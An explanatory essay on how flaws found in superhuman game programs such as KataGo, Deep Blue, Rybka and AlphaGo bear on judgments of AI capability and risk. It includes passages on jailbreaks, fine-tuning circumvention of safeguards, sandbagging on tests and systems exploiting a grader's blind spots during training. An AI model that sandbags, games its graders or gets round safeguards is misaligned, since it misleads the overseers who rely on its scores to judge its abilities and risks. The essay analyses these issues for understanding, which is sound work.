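# How discovered flaws in superhuman AI systems change beliefs about their capability and risk

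## What a flaw can be evidence about

AI systems now beat the best people at many tasks, but people sometimes find ways to make a system fail at the task it does best. They found such flaws in chess computers in the 1990s, and have since found them in programs that play the board game Go and in language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some observers conclude that the system was never as capable as its makers claimed, and others that it is more dangerous than they had thought. How far either conclusion is right depends on what the failure is evidence about.

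In the game of Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and Lee later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". KataGo, a free program by David Wu, is stronger than AlphaGo was. Yet Kellin Pelrine, whom Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* placed one level below the top amateur rank, has beaten it repeatedly. *Human games*, a set of records from his research team, shows him winning 14 of 15 games, with no computer helping him during play, against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS. He also beat that bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top human player would win almost every game against anyone. He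 won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones that it wrongly rated as safe.

The scientist and author Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, took Pelrine's wins as support for his old doubt that AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" rather than relying on masses of data. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the research behind the wins, who had told the Financial Times that people were "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Others on the research team, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), warned in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that if programs this strong can have such simple faults without anyone noticing, later and more powerful systems may too, including systems that run critical infrastructure or trade automatically. A person could consistently hold both views, because Marcus was questioning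 whether the machine understood Go, while Gleave and colleagues were warning about the risk from later systems.

### Some terms

Part of the trouble is the word "superhuman", which describes an AI system that beats the best people at a task under ordinary conditions. Such a system can still fail under unusual conditions, so KataGo can be superhuman and still lose to Pelrine. Russell's remark was about superhuman *intelligence*, which is a much bigger claim than a record of won games.

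A flaw is any systematic failure of a system, whether or not someone can cause it on purpose. The usual security term, "vulnerability", is narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, defines it as a weakness or flaw that a malicious actor could use to cause harm. A chatbot that regularly invents references has a flaw even if nobody attacks it. An exploit is a repeatable way of making a system fail by using a flaw. KataGo's flaw is that it misjudges ring-shaped groups, and the exploit is the sequence of play that creates such a group. Pelrine won 14 out of 15 games with it, which shows that it was repeatable.

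A safeguard is training, a filter or an access rule meant to stop a language model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) similarly defines a jailbreak in its glossary of attacks on machine learning as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". That definition includes failed attempts, although most people use the word only for attempts that work.

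### How a Go program chooses a move

KataGo and related programs combine a neural network with a search, which Gleave and colleagues compare to a human player's intuition and simulation. The neural network, a program that has learned from examples, takes in a board position and estimates who will win. It also gives each possible next move a probability, which is higher for moves that look promising. The search starts from the current position and follows a line of likely moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It uses the network to evaluate that position, then starts again. The number of positions the program examines before each move is its number of visits, and more visits make its play stronger.

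The search cannot look at everything, so it needs a rule for where to look next. David Wu set out KataGo's in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). At each fork the program follows the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions already examined after move c, P(c) is the probability the network gives that move, N(c) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position. The V term favors moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favors moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks for each move as the search tries that move more often.

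The network learns by self-play, in which KataGo plays huge numbers of games against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the results of the search and its evaluations match the final results of the games. This produces very strong play, but V(c) is an average of the network's own evaluations, so if the network misjudges a whole family of positions, the search will average many copies of the same mistake. Extra visits then help only once the program looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network judges correctly.

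### What a rating measures

The usual measure of a player's strength is the Elo rating, a single number worked out from results against other rated players. Only differences between ratings matter. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player has a 50 percent chance of beating an equally rated opponent and about a 91 percent chance of beating one rated 400 points lower. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) uses this scale to estimate the strength of its target, KataGo. KataGo's network alone, with no search, had an estimated rating of about 2738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits per move, its rating was about 3063, enough for the world's top 500. With 512 visits, it was about 4500, while the best human player at the time was rated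 3845. By the formula, KataGo would win about 98 of 100 games against that player.

Wang and colleagues derived the figure of 4500 indirectly, not from games between KataGo and the world champion. They started from another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They assumed that it would beat the strongest human at least 90 percent of the time, then used games between programs to compare it with KataGo. This method works only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. They state this assumption, but their main result contradicts it.

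That result concerned an adversarial policy, a program trained only to beat one particular system, not to play well in general. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Taken at face value, that win rate would put it about 600 Elo points above KataGo and far above every human who has ever played. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, then played the adversarial policy twice and won both games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Giving each player a single rating cannot account for these results, because the novice beats the adversarial policy, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who would beat the novice. An Elo rating is a good summary of how a player does against the sort of opponents whose games produced it, but it does not measure how the player does against someone who has studied its particular weaknesses. Pelrine's wins therefore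 do not show that KataGo's rating was wrong.

### Four beliefs that a flaw might change

Someone who hears about a flaw might change their mind about any of these:

1. typical performance, or how well the system does on the cases it usually meets;
2. worst-case performance, or how well it does on the cases hardest for it, including those an opponent picks;
3. the harm that people could do by misusing it;
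4. the harm that could come from the system's own actions, with nobody intending it.

The two kinds of harm follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which separates malicious use from malfunctions. The report counts as malfunctions both everyday unreliability and "loss of control", in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

Pelrine's wins should hardly change anyone's view of KataGo's typical performance. The large rings needed to exploit the weakness rarely come up in games between people, and Wang and colleagues note that enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 without, as far as they knew, anyone exploiting it. A player who relied on KataGo to review games before the discovery had good reason to keep doing so.

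The estimate of worst-case performance should fall a lot. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) propose a demanding but reasonable standard: nobody should be able to make a Go program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. KataGo failed to meet it. They also ask how much computing power an attacker needs to train a winning adversary, and whether the program can defend itself by searching more during play. These questions are useful because every complicated system has a worst case, and a flaw that takes a lot of computing power to find is much less of a problem than one an amateur can learn from game records.

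The same finding can also raise the estimate of harm from a system's own actions, though less directly. Many proposals for making AI systems behave as intended use one AI to grade another. Gleave and colleagues argue that if the grader has a blind spot like KataGo's, the system in training can earn better marks by exploiting the blind spot than by doing the job, and so may learn to pursue the wrong goal very competently. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from a board game, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The estimate of harm should therefore rise by less than the estimate of worst-case performance falls.

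Flaws in everyday use are also mixed evidence about risk. When a language model keeps writing faulty code on ordinary requests, that lowers estimates of its typical performance and raises estimates of accidental harm, especially for agents, which act with little supervision and so give people less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. But the same flaws make one kind of accident, loss of control, less likely, because an agent that can't complete a long task without serious mistakes would struggle to escape human control. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas.

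Suppose a tester gets past a model's safeguards and obtains instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Whether or not the instructions are accurate, the safeguards have failed, and the model's worst-case performance at refusing looks worse. Accurate instructions also make the possible harm from misuse look greater, while confidently wrong ones suggest that the model is less useful to an attacker than the tester may have feared. The harm depends on the capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow, so accurate instructions that anyone could find in a library add little.

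A failure can even be a reason to think a system *more* capable. The same experts report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. They define "sandbagging" as a model performing below its true ability on a test, possibly to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. An investigator who discovers that sandbagging caused a model's poor score on a test of dangerous skills should raise their estimates of both what the model can do and the harm from its own actions.

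### A lost game and a jailbreak

KataGo's defeats are failures of skill and chatbot jailbreaks are failures of a safeguard, though people often talk about them as the same sort of event. In both, somebody looked for a weak spot and found one, and the worst case turned out much worse than the typical case. But KataGo was trained to win, so its loss to Pelrine shows something it cannot do. When a jailbroken model gives a clear and correct answer to a question it should have refused, the answer shows that the model's makers cannot reliably restrict what it can do, not that the model is incompetent.

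Failures at a task and failures of a safeguard should therefore affect estimates of danger differently. The more often a program fails at a task, the less good or harm anyone can expect from its work on that task. A safeguard failure matters more when the model is more capable, because getting past a weak model's refusals unlocks very little, while the same trick on an expert model could unlock a great deal. In 2025 several developers put additional safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A jailbreak of such a model should raise estimates of its risk without lowering estimates of its capability.

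The line between the two is not perfectly clean. Recognizing a harmful request in innocent wording is itself a skill, and users can sometimes still get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A model that falls for this has failed to notice what it was helping with, which is some evidence about its understanding. I would not call it strong evidence about the rest of its abilities, 

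though, since a model can miss the purpose of a request and still answer it expertly. Many safeguards also sit outside the model altogether, as filters or access rules, and a failure there reveals nothing about the model's skill. With open-weight models, whose inner parameters anyone can download, an attacker can simply retrain the model until it stops refusing. NIST lists this as "fine-tuning circumvention", and it works on clever and dull models alike. The overlap runs the other way when the safeguard is itself an AI system, such as a filter that reads requests and blocks the harmful ones. A blind spot in the filter is then a failure of skill in the filter and a failure of a safeguard for the model behind it.

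An update is a change in how probable someone thinks a claim is, based on evidence. A finding helps decide between rival views only if those views predicted it differently. The existence of a weakness in KataGo hardly meets that test. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, perfect play is out of reach, and Wang and colleagues assumed the program had weaknesses. But they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, given its huge lead over human players and its training entirely through contests. It was much less predictable that an amateur could learn an exploit and win with it unaided.

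## Chess engines: flaws misread, exploited and outgrown

Chess players faced these questions long before Go players did, and in the best-known case a flaw made the machine look stronger. In May 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov played a six-game rematch in New York against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and he won the first game. According to a University of Alberta match report (1997), many spectators and experts then began talking about a rout.

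### A bug that looked like deep calculation

Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue was losing but could have held out longer by giving check with a rook. Instead, it moved the rook to an apparently pointless square and resigned one move later. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, said in Foo's radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014) that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but "at the last second" a bug made it play a random one.

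Campbell had already told this story to the statistician Nate Silver, whose book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) made it famous. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who started the Deep Blue project, had told it ten years earlier in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. Hsu traced the bug to the way the program handled its time limits. The bug had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game, and a colleague fixed it on the night after game 1.

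Kasparov's team knew none of this. According to ianb104's reader review of Hsu's *Behind Deep Blue*, they spent that night trying to explain the move and decided that Deep Blue had rejected the natural check because it saw a very distant checkmate at the end of it. Boyd, in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, adds that Kasparov used his own chess computer to reach this conclusion. By these accounts, he came away thinking more highly of Deep Blue, even though he had just beaten it.

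The reasoning was plausible, because if a strong program almost never plays at random, a move that makes no sense is more likely to be deep than broken. The check may well have been hopeless. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints grandmaster John Nunn's 1997 analysis, in which Kasparov gets a new queen even after the check. The team's mistake was to assume that Deep Blue had played the other move because the check was hopeless.

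How much this affected the match is disputed. Campbell theorizes that Kasparov overestimated the machine from then on, but he told Foo that only Kasparov could confirm it. Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, passed on the answer that the idea was "ridiculous" and that the move had no influence on his later play. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first doubted that the bug existed. He accepted it once others in the online discussion quoted Hsu's pages, but he still called its effect on Kasparov speculation. I think he is about right that the effect is a guess, although the bug itself is well documented.

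There is better evidence that he overrated the machine in game 2. Kasparov liked to offer computers a pawn as bait, because they usually took it. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, describes how Deep Blue declined the pawn and made two quiet moves that shut down Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov was so surprised that he hinted at human help. Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, reports that he compared the game to Diego Maradona's illegal "hand of God" goal of 1986. Yet Deep Blue's last move was a mistake that seemed to let Kasparov force a draw, and he resigned without looking for it. Greengard's explanation was that Kasparov couldn't believe a machine would "play like God, then play like an idiot in the same game". (Chess players still argue about whether the draw was there. According to one poster in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, a forum thread, Kasparov's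 own 2017 book says that he really was lost.)

Deep Blue's logs give a more ordinary explanation for its quiet play. Hyatt posted the entry for the second of the quiet moves. For the first ten levels of its search, the program favored a queen attack. At the eleventh, after about three minutes, the deeper search lowered its evaluation of that plan from 55 to 32 hundredths of a pawn, so the program switched to a bishop move rated at 37.

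Kasparov's team had mistaken the glitch for deep calculation, and journalists later confused it with a very good move from game 2. Finley (2012) conflated the two in Wired, and TIME suggested in 2015 that the game 2 move that made Kasparov suspect cheating may have been the glitch. But when Albert Silver gave three leading programs of 2015 the position in which Deep Blue declined the pawn, all three chose Deep Blue's move.

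### Playing against the machine's horizon

Kasparov's bait was anti-computer play, which means choosing moves because computers handle the resulting positions badly, even if other moves would be better against a person. It worked because of how chess programs of that time chose moves. They searched possible moves, the replies, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. They then scored each final position, mostly by counting the pieces, and picked the move that led to the best score they could force.

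The program calculated nothing beyond that depth, so it could walk into a loss that was one move further away, or give up pawns just to delay the loss past that point. Programmers call this the horizon effect. *24 February 1993*, by JBNielsen, gives an example from a rapid game in Copenhagen, where a machine called Deep Blue went from a good position to a lost one in a few moves against the Danish player Svend Hamann. Later analysis showed that it needed only a few more seconds to avoid the bad moves.

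Closed positions make the problem worse. When the pawns block each other, captures are rare and a useful plan can take twenty moves. A person can decide to move a knight to the other side of the board and then open a file, but the program gives nearly equal scores to hundreds of harmless moves.

Kasparov tried to get such positions in games 3 and 4, both of which were drawn, and at times Deep Blue did seem to have no plan. In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014) found one move in game 3 where Deep Blue's preference changed at every level of the search, until it settled on moving its king into the corner. Nunn wrote that the computer could not find a constructive plan. In game 4 he condemned a knight move and a pawn advance that exposed Deep Blue's king. But Komodo 8, a much stronger program, evaluated the king move in game 3 as doing no real harm, and in game 4 it chose the same knight move and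 pawn advance. Nunn also thought at the time that Kasparov had missed a win late in game 4, but Komodo found a defense, and the logs show that Deep Blue had already found it too. Some of the play that looked weak to a grandmaster was good but unfamiliar.

Anti-computer play can also go wrong when the player's idea of the computer is out of date. In game 6 Kasparov allowed a knight sacrifice that wrecked his position, and he lost in 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match 3½–2½. Most observers thought he had mixed up the order of his moves, and Chabris reports that Kasparov's spokesman confirmed it. Kasparov later gave a different account, quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. He said he had expected the machine to retreat, because computers didn't give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. But IBM's grandmasters had put the sacrifice in Deep Blue's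 library of prepared openings, so it played the move at once.

### Nakamura against Rybka

A cleaner success came in 2008, when the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess program, in an online game with three minutes per side for the whole game. *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how he closed the position, then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka then had more material but no way to break through.

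A player can claim a draw if fifty moves by each side pass without a capture or a pawn move. Suppose Rybka scored its position as two pawns ahead, based on its piece count. Once the fifty-move limit came within its search horizon, moving its pieces back and forth would score zero, the value of a draw. A pawn advance that reset the count might still score one and a half, so Rybka would choose it, even if the advance opened the position to the opponent's pieces and lost the game. SamCopeland says that Rybka did overpress in this way to avoid the draw.

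*Nakamura CRUSHES Rybka in 271 Moves (+ Video)*, by michechess89, reports that the game lasted 271 moves and also mentions the horizon effect. Each player had about two-thirds of a second per move. Nakamura could play that fast because most of his moves were waiting moves that needed no thought, but the pace left Rybka very little time to search.

Two commentators sensibly don't treat the game as a sign that Rybka was bad at chess. Coleman (2022), in *Rybka vs Nakamura*, says that Nakamura took advantage of "a flaw in the engine" and in the same sentence calls Rybka one of the strongest engines of its day. SamCopeland credits an "incredible anti-computer strategy". A single very fast game, remembered because it was so unusual, is also weak evidence of how often the method would have worked with hours on the clock.

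### How the exploit wore out

In May 1997 Frederic Friedel, a computer-chess expert who worked with Kasparov, predicted in Sports Illustrated's *Tangled Up in Blue* that the computer would be "unbeatable in five or 10 years". He was nearly right. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as champion, drew a match with the program Fritz in 2002. Kasparov drew with it in 2003, and Kramnik lost to it in 2006. Finley notes that nobody could change the program between games in these matches, which removed one of the main complaints about Deep Blue.

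In 2014 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky wrote in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that even Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, would have no chance in a short match against a top program on decent hardware. Naroditsky was about to play Stockfish 5 with help from the 2008 version of Rybka, to see whether a grandmaster could make up the difference between an old program and a new one. That August Nakamura played four games against Stockfish, two with Rybka's help and two with an extra pawn, and won none. A year later ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* described a match in which Komodo started most games two pawns down against the grandmaster Petr Neuman, who drew the first two games. By 2025 a version of Leela Chess Zero trained to play without one of its knights was beating grandmasters in fast games online.

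The old exploit stopped working partly because programs could search further ahead. In game 4 of the 1997 match, Deep Blue spent more than nine minutes on its controversial pawn advance and reached a nominal depth of 11. Komodo 8 reached depth 30 on the same position in under 13 minutes, and its main line ran for 25 moves. The depths are not directly comparable because newer programs skip far more of the unpromising moves, but this lets them follow a slow plan to its end. Scoring also improved when Stockfish added a small neural network to evaluate positions in 2020, so a rook stuck behind its own pawns no longer has to count as much as an active one.

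General strength also mattered, because a program can keep a flaw and still win before a human opponent can exploit it. To repeat what Nakamura did, a player has to lock the pawns, give up material without losing, and then wait for the program to overreach. A stronger program can open the position before the player is ready, or punish one careless waiting move.

### Fortresses and the Penrose puzzle

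The clearest flaws that survived involve fortresses, positions where the side with much less material can't be beaten because the stronger side has no way in. A program that mainly counts pieces will score the stronger side as winning. Searching deeper may not help, because there is no breakthrough to find and the program can't search far enough to rule one out. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko's *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (2012) uses the program's score to test for fortresses. The score should rise in a position that is really winning, as deeper search gets closer to the win, but it tends to stay flat in a fortress.

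The physicist Roger Penrose has long used such positions to argue that human understanding is more than computation. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he showed one in which Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had a safe draw behind a wall of pawns. It used one of the pawns to capture a rook, which broke the wall and turned the draw into a loss.

In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published another puzzle of this kind. White has a king and four pawns against Black's king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Programs of the time rated the position as an easy win for Black, but a person can check by hand that it is a draw. Black can move only the bishops, because the king, queen, rooks and pawns are jammed together on one side of the board. All three bishops travel on dark squares, so they can never attack White's pawns, which all stand on light squares. They can't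 attack White's king either if it moves diagonally and stays on light squares. White just has to leave the two rooks alone, because capturing one would let Black's other pieces out.

The institute invited people to solve the puzzle and describe how they had done it, hoping to learn how human insight works. The Telegraph told its readers that the puzzle held the key to human consciousness, but it showed much less than that. A program that misjudges the score can still play the right moves if every other move looks even worse, so the error doesn't necessarily lose the game. The position is also very unlikely to come up, since a player starts with only one dark-squared bishop and Black would need to have promoted two pawns to bishops. A short program could also prove the draw by listing which black pieces can move and which squares they can reach, so people's ability to find the answer quickly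 is no evidence that they do something a computer can't.

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a group of players to use different styles of chess. Each player was based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The group solved twice as many hard puzzles as AlphaZero alone, including positions of Penrose's type. AlphaZero's blind spot seems to have come partly from always playing the same kind of chess.

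### Finding mistakes without a stronger player

A person can prove the right answer in Penrose's position, so it is easy to see that a program has misjudged it. In most positions nobody can do this, and the best available evaluation comes from another program. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr avoided this problem in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) by looking for pairs of positions that must have the same value, even if nobody knows what it is. If a program scores the two positions differently, at least one of the scores is wrong.

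They tested Leela Chess Zero, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, with several such rules. When a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation. Swapping the colors of all the pieces, and whose turn it is, should only swap who is ahead. If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing. And the score shouldn't jump after the program plays its own recommended move. Large disagreements were rare, but in some cases Leela, which beats every human, rated two equivalent boards as favoring opposite sides, so at least one of the ratings had to be wrong.

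This is strong evidence that Leela's evaluations are flawed, but it doesn't help an opponent much in beating the program. The test shows that one of two scores is wrong without showing which. An opponent would have to know which score is wrong, reach one of the rare positions in a real game, and then outplay Leela from there.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues searched for mistakes that a person could recognize. They worked mainly with Go, where it is easy to add a stone that makes no difference to the game. They added one or two such stones to positions from AlphaGo Zero's games against itself and looked for cases where the program being tested then chose a clearly bad move. With two added stones, they found a losing move by KataGo in 58 percent of the games when it ran 50 simulations per move. Amateur players checked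 a sample of the results and agreed that 90 percent of the moves were obviously inferior. But the researchers placed the extra stones themselves, whereas a real opponent would have to spend a turn on each one while the program also made its own moves.

Chess therefore gives good support to the limited claim that a superhuman system can keep serious flaws for years while no person can win by using them. Fortresses are a good example, because even a perfect one only saves a draw for a player who is already losing. The ring was far more dangerous to KataGo, because an amateur could build one on purpose and win. A chess program that is strong against people may also still be vulnerable to another program, which can search for weaknesses through millions of games and doesn't get tired in long ones.

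## AlphaGo's lost game in 2016

Lee Sedol played AlphaGo five times in seven days in March 2016, so he had much less time to look for weaknesses than chess players had with their computers. Players, researchers and journalists commented after every game, and their comments show how beliefs about the program changed almost day by day.

### The first three games

Most professionals expected Lee to win easily. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October, but according to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*, those games caused little alarm, partly because the program played familiar openings and made visible mistakes. Both Lee and Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player, predicted that Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1.

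AlphaGo won the first game. Alex Irpan, who worked on machine learning, posted notes on Facebook after each game and later republished them almost unedited to avoid hindsight bias. After game 1, people were already predicting a 5–0 win for the machine and declaring Go dead, but Irpan objected that one game couldn't support those claims. After game 2, he thought 5–0 was possible himself. Lynn, a Korea specialist writing that week, reported that Lee was "nearly speechless" and that Japan's top player, Iyama Yuta, called the results "frightening". Ke Jie now gave himself only a 60 to 70 percent chance against the program.

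Commentators first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 was a mistake, and later called it brilliant. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that this figure came from a network that had learned to predict human moves from about 30 million examples. It measures how unusual a move is for a strong human player, not whether the move is good.

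Move 37 had given spectators a reason to distrust their own judgment, and Irpan added another. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to win regardless of margin, so a move that gave up points might make a narrow win safer. He wrote that if the program kept winning, people who saw it waste points should suspect "consolidation" before an error.

In game 3, Lee tried a form of anti-computer play. Earlier Go programs had handled complicated ko fights badly, so he started a ko fight. A ko is a position in which the players could recapture each other's stones forever if the rules didn't forbid it. AlphaGo handled the fight well and won the match.

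David Silver, AlphaGo's lead programmer, knew about a flaw that the public didn't. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver*, he recalled that before the match everyone on the team held up fingers to show how many games they expected to win, and he held up four. In about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, misjudging a position for tens of moves. Otherwise, it seemed to play far better than any human.

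Suppose that AlphaGo had a delusion in one game in five, lost each of those games and won all the others. Even with this serious flaw, its chance of winning the first three games, the streak that made it look invincible, would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. After those wins, someone who had initially thought "it never loses to people" and "it loses one game in five" equally likely should have been only about 66 percent confident in the first view. Under the same assumptions, Lee had a 67 percent chance of winning at least one of the five games.

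### Game 4

Lee played White in game 4, on March 13. According to Garlock, the American professional Michael Redmond said that Lee had been trying since game 2 to take territory early and then invade AlphaGo's large area at the last minute. This strategy had failed until then, and AlphaGo was ahead again for the first half of game 4. But at move 78 Lee wedged a stone into the middle of AlphaGo's position. The Chinese commentator Gu Li called it "God's Move".

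AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake, though not an obvious one. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, tweeted that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well until move 87. WFDD's *After three losses master Go player scores win against computer* quotes his clarification that by "thought" he meant only the output of its value network, which estimates the chance of winning. That estimate was about 70 percent at move 79 and dropped sharply at move 87.

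AlphaGo then made a run of very bad moves. *Lee Se-dol shows AlphaGo beatable* (Yoon, 2016) describes a stone on the right edge that commentators found "difficult to understand" and another in the bottom left corner, while the center needed help. The Korean professional Song Tae-gon said this could be the start of AlphaGo's "self-destruction". Irpan, who had played about ten games of Go in his life, could see that one of the moves was awful. AlphaGo then returned to normal play and narrowed the gap, but Lee held on with only 60 seconds for each move, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

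AlphaGo's mistake at move 79 and its later bad moves probably had different causes. After looking at the logs, Hassabis said that AlphaGo had given Lee's move 78 a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. He explains in TechCentral.ie's *Google's AlphaGo beats world champion 4-1* (2016) that this made all of AlphaGo's earlier searching useless, and that it misjudged the position for a while afterwards.

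KataGo's formula, which descends from AlphaGo's, shows how such a low probability affects the search. If two moves look equally good but the network gives one a probability of 30 percent and the other 1 in 10,000, the search tries the first about 3,000 times before trying the second once. AlphaGo had therefore probably spent very little time on the wedge. Uberdude points out in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that a Go program can normally reuse its earlier search when the opponent moves, but here AlphaGo had little to reuse.

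The low probability can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo found move 37, which had about the same probability. Once Lee's stone was on the board, AlphaGo could search for replies to it directly, yet it chose a bad one and still put its chances of winning at 70 percent. Aja Huang of DeepMind suggested two possible causes in a talk that June, with a question mark after each, according to notes posted in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (wineandgolover, 2016). Either the right reply was too deep for the search to reach, or the value network had trained on too few similar positions.

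The bad moves from 87 onward look more like a known problem with Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to look ahead. In the continuations the search examines, the opponent plays like AlphaGo itself. Suppose AlphaGo is losing and has a 10 percent chance of winning with solid play. A crude threat would win if the opponent overlooked it, and the opponent does so in 15 percent of the continuations. AlphaGo therefore plays the threat, Lee answers it immediately, and AlphaGo's position is slightly worse. On the next turn, the same calculation favors another crude threat.

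A person in that position would assume that Lee wouldn't fall for it, and would limit the damage and wait for a better chance. Irpan said that weaker Go programs had failed in this way before, and he had seen something similar in his own work on tic-tac-toe. When the opponent had two ways to complete a line, his program blocked neither and started a line of its own, because it could win only if it got an extra turn. He trusted this explanation of game 4 most, but he doubted anyone could confirm it, because each of AlphaGo's moves came from millions of calculations by networks that nobody could interpret.

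AlphaGo lost the lead through a mistake at move 79, before it played the moves that made it look stupid. The mistake was harder to notice than those later moves and more worrying, because AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning didn't reflect it for eight moves.

### "Superhuman with bugs"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of advanced AI for many years, wrote an essay on AlphaGo after game 2 and posted it during game 3. Two days after AlphaGo lost game 4, the Future of Life Institute republished the essay with his added notes. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives his view both before and after the loss.

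In the original text he made fun of the professionals who thought they had seen AlphaGo make mistakes. He compared them to people who think they can spot an exploitable pattern in stock prices just by looking. Stock prices are sometimes wrong, and AlphaGo didn't play perfectly either, but he thought no onlooker could tell where the errors were. In his view, a person who preferred a different move from AlphaGo's should conclude that their own move was worse than it looked or that AlphaGo's was better than it looked. He even thought AlphaGo might beat Lee after giving him a one-stone head start.

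This was a much stronger claim than saying that AlphaGo would win the match. A program can beat the best player four times out of five and still make mistakes that any professional can point out, as AlphaGo did in game 4.

In his notes, Yudkowsky wrote that the loss had surprised him and had "at least partially invalidated" the essay. He thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs" rather than only slightly better than Lee, meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand and a few were "actually stupid". He used "Kasparov Window" to mean the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still learn its flaws and sometimes win by exploiting them. He wrote that this window "may be generally wider than I thought". He still applied his original argument to chess, where he thought programs had left the window years before.

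In effect, Yudkowsky lowered his estimate of AlphaGo's worst-case performance but kept a high estimate of its typical performance, which was a sensible response to one loss in four games. He also treated the loss as bad news about risk. He hoped to avoid this combination of strong typical performance and poor worst-case performance in artificial general intelligence (AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work), and admitted that his institute hadn't thought about it in much detail.

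However, Game 4 was weak evidence for a wider window. It showed that AlphaGo had a flaw, but Lee had no reliable way to exploit it, since the same strategy had failed in the previous two games. An amateur's repeated wins against KataGo years later were much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's new view.

### What the win meant to other people

Yoon reported that people hailed the result as a "victory for humans". The American Go E-Journal (2016) collected headlines including Wired's "Consolation Win" and Scientific American's "Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?" In Slate, New America's *Be Like Lee* (2016) called the wedge a "transcendent moment of genius". At the press conference, a journalist asked whether DeepMind had used a weaker, single-machine version of the program. DeepMind said it had used the same version as before.

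Lee thought he had found two weaknesses. He said that AlphaGo seemed to have more trouble with the black stones, and that it showed "some kind of bug" in unexpected positions. There was little evidence for the first idea, because AlphaGo had played black in only two of the games and had won one of them with move 37. Lee then asked to play black himself in game 5, because he thought a win with black would be worth more, so that game could not test the idea.

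The most important question that day was about medicine. According to Irpan's record, a journalist said that experts had seen AlphaGo make moves that made no sense but had hesitated to call them mistakes. The journalist asked what would happen if a medical system recommended something that looked wrong and doctors followed it because they assumed its judgment was better than theirs.

Hassabis replied that AlphaGo was a prototype and he wouldn't call it "a beta, or even an alpha". He said DeepMind was playing a game partly to test its methods against strong players, and that software for healthcare would need stringent testing first.

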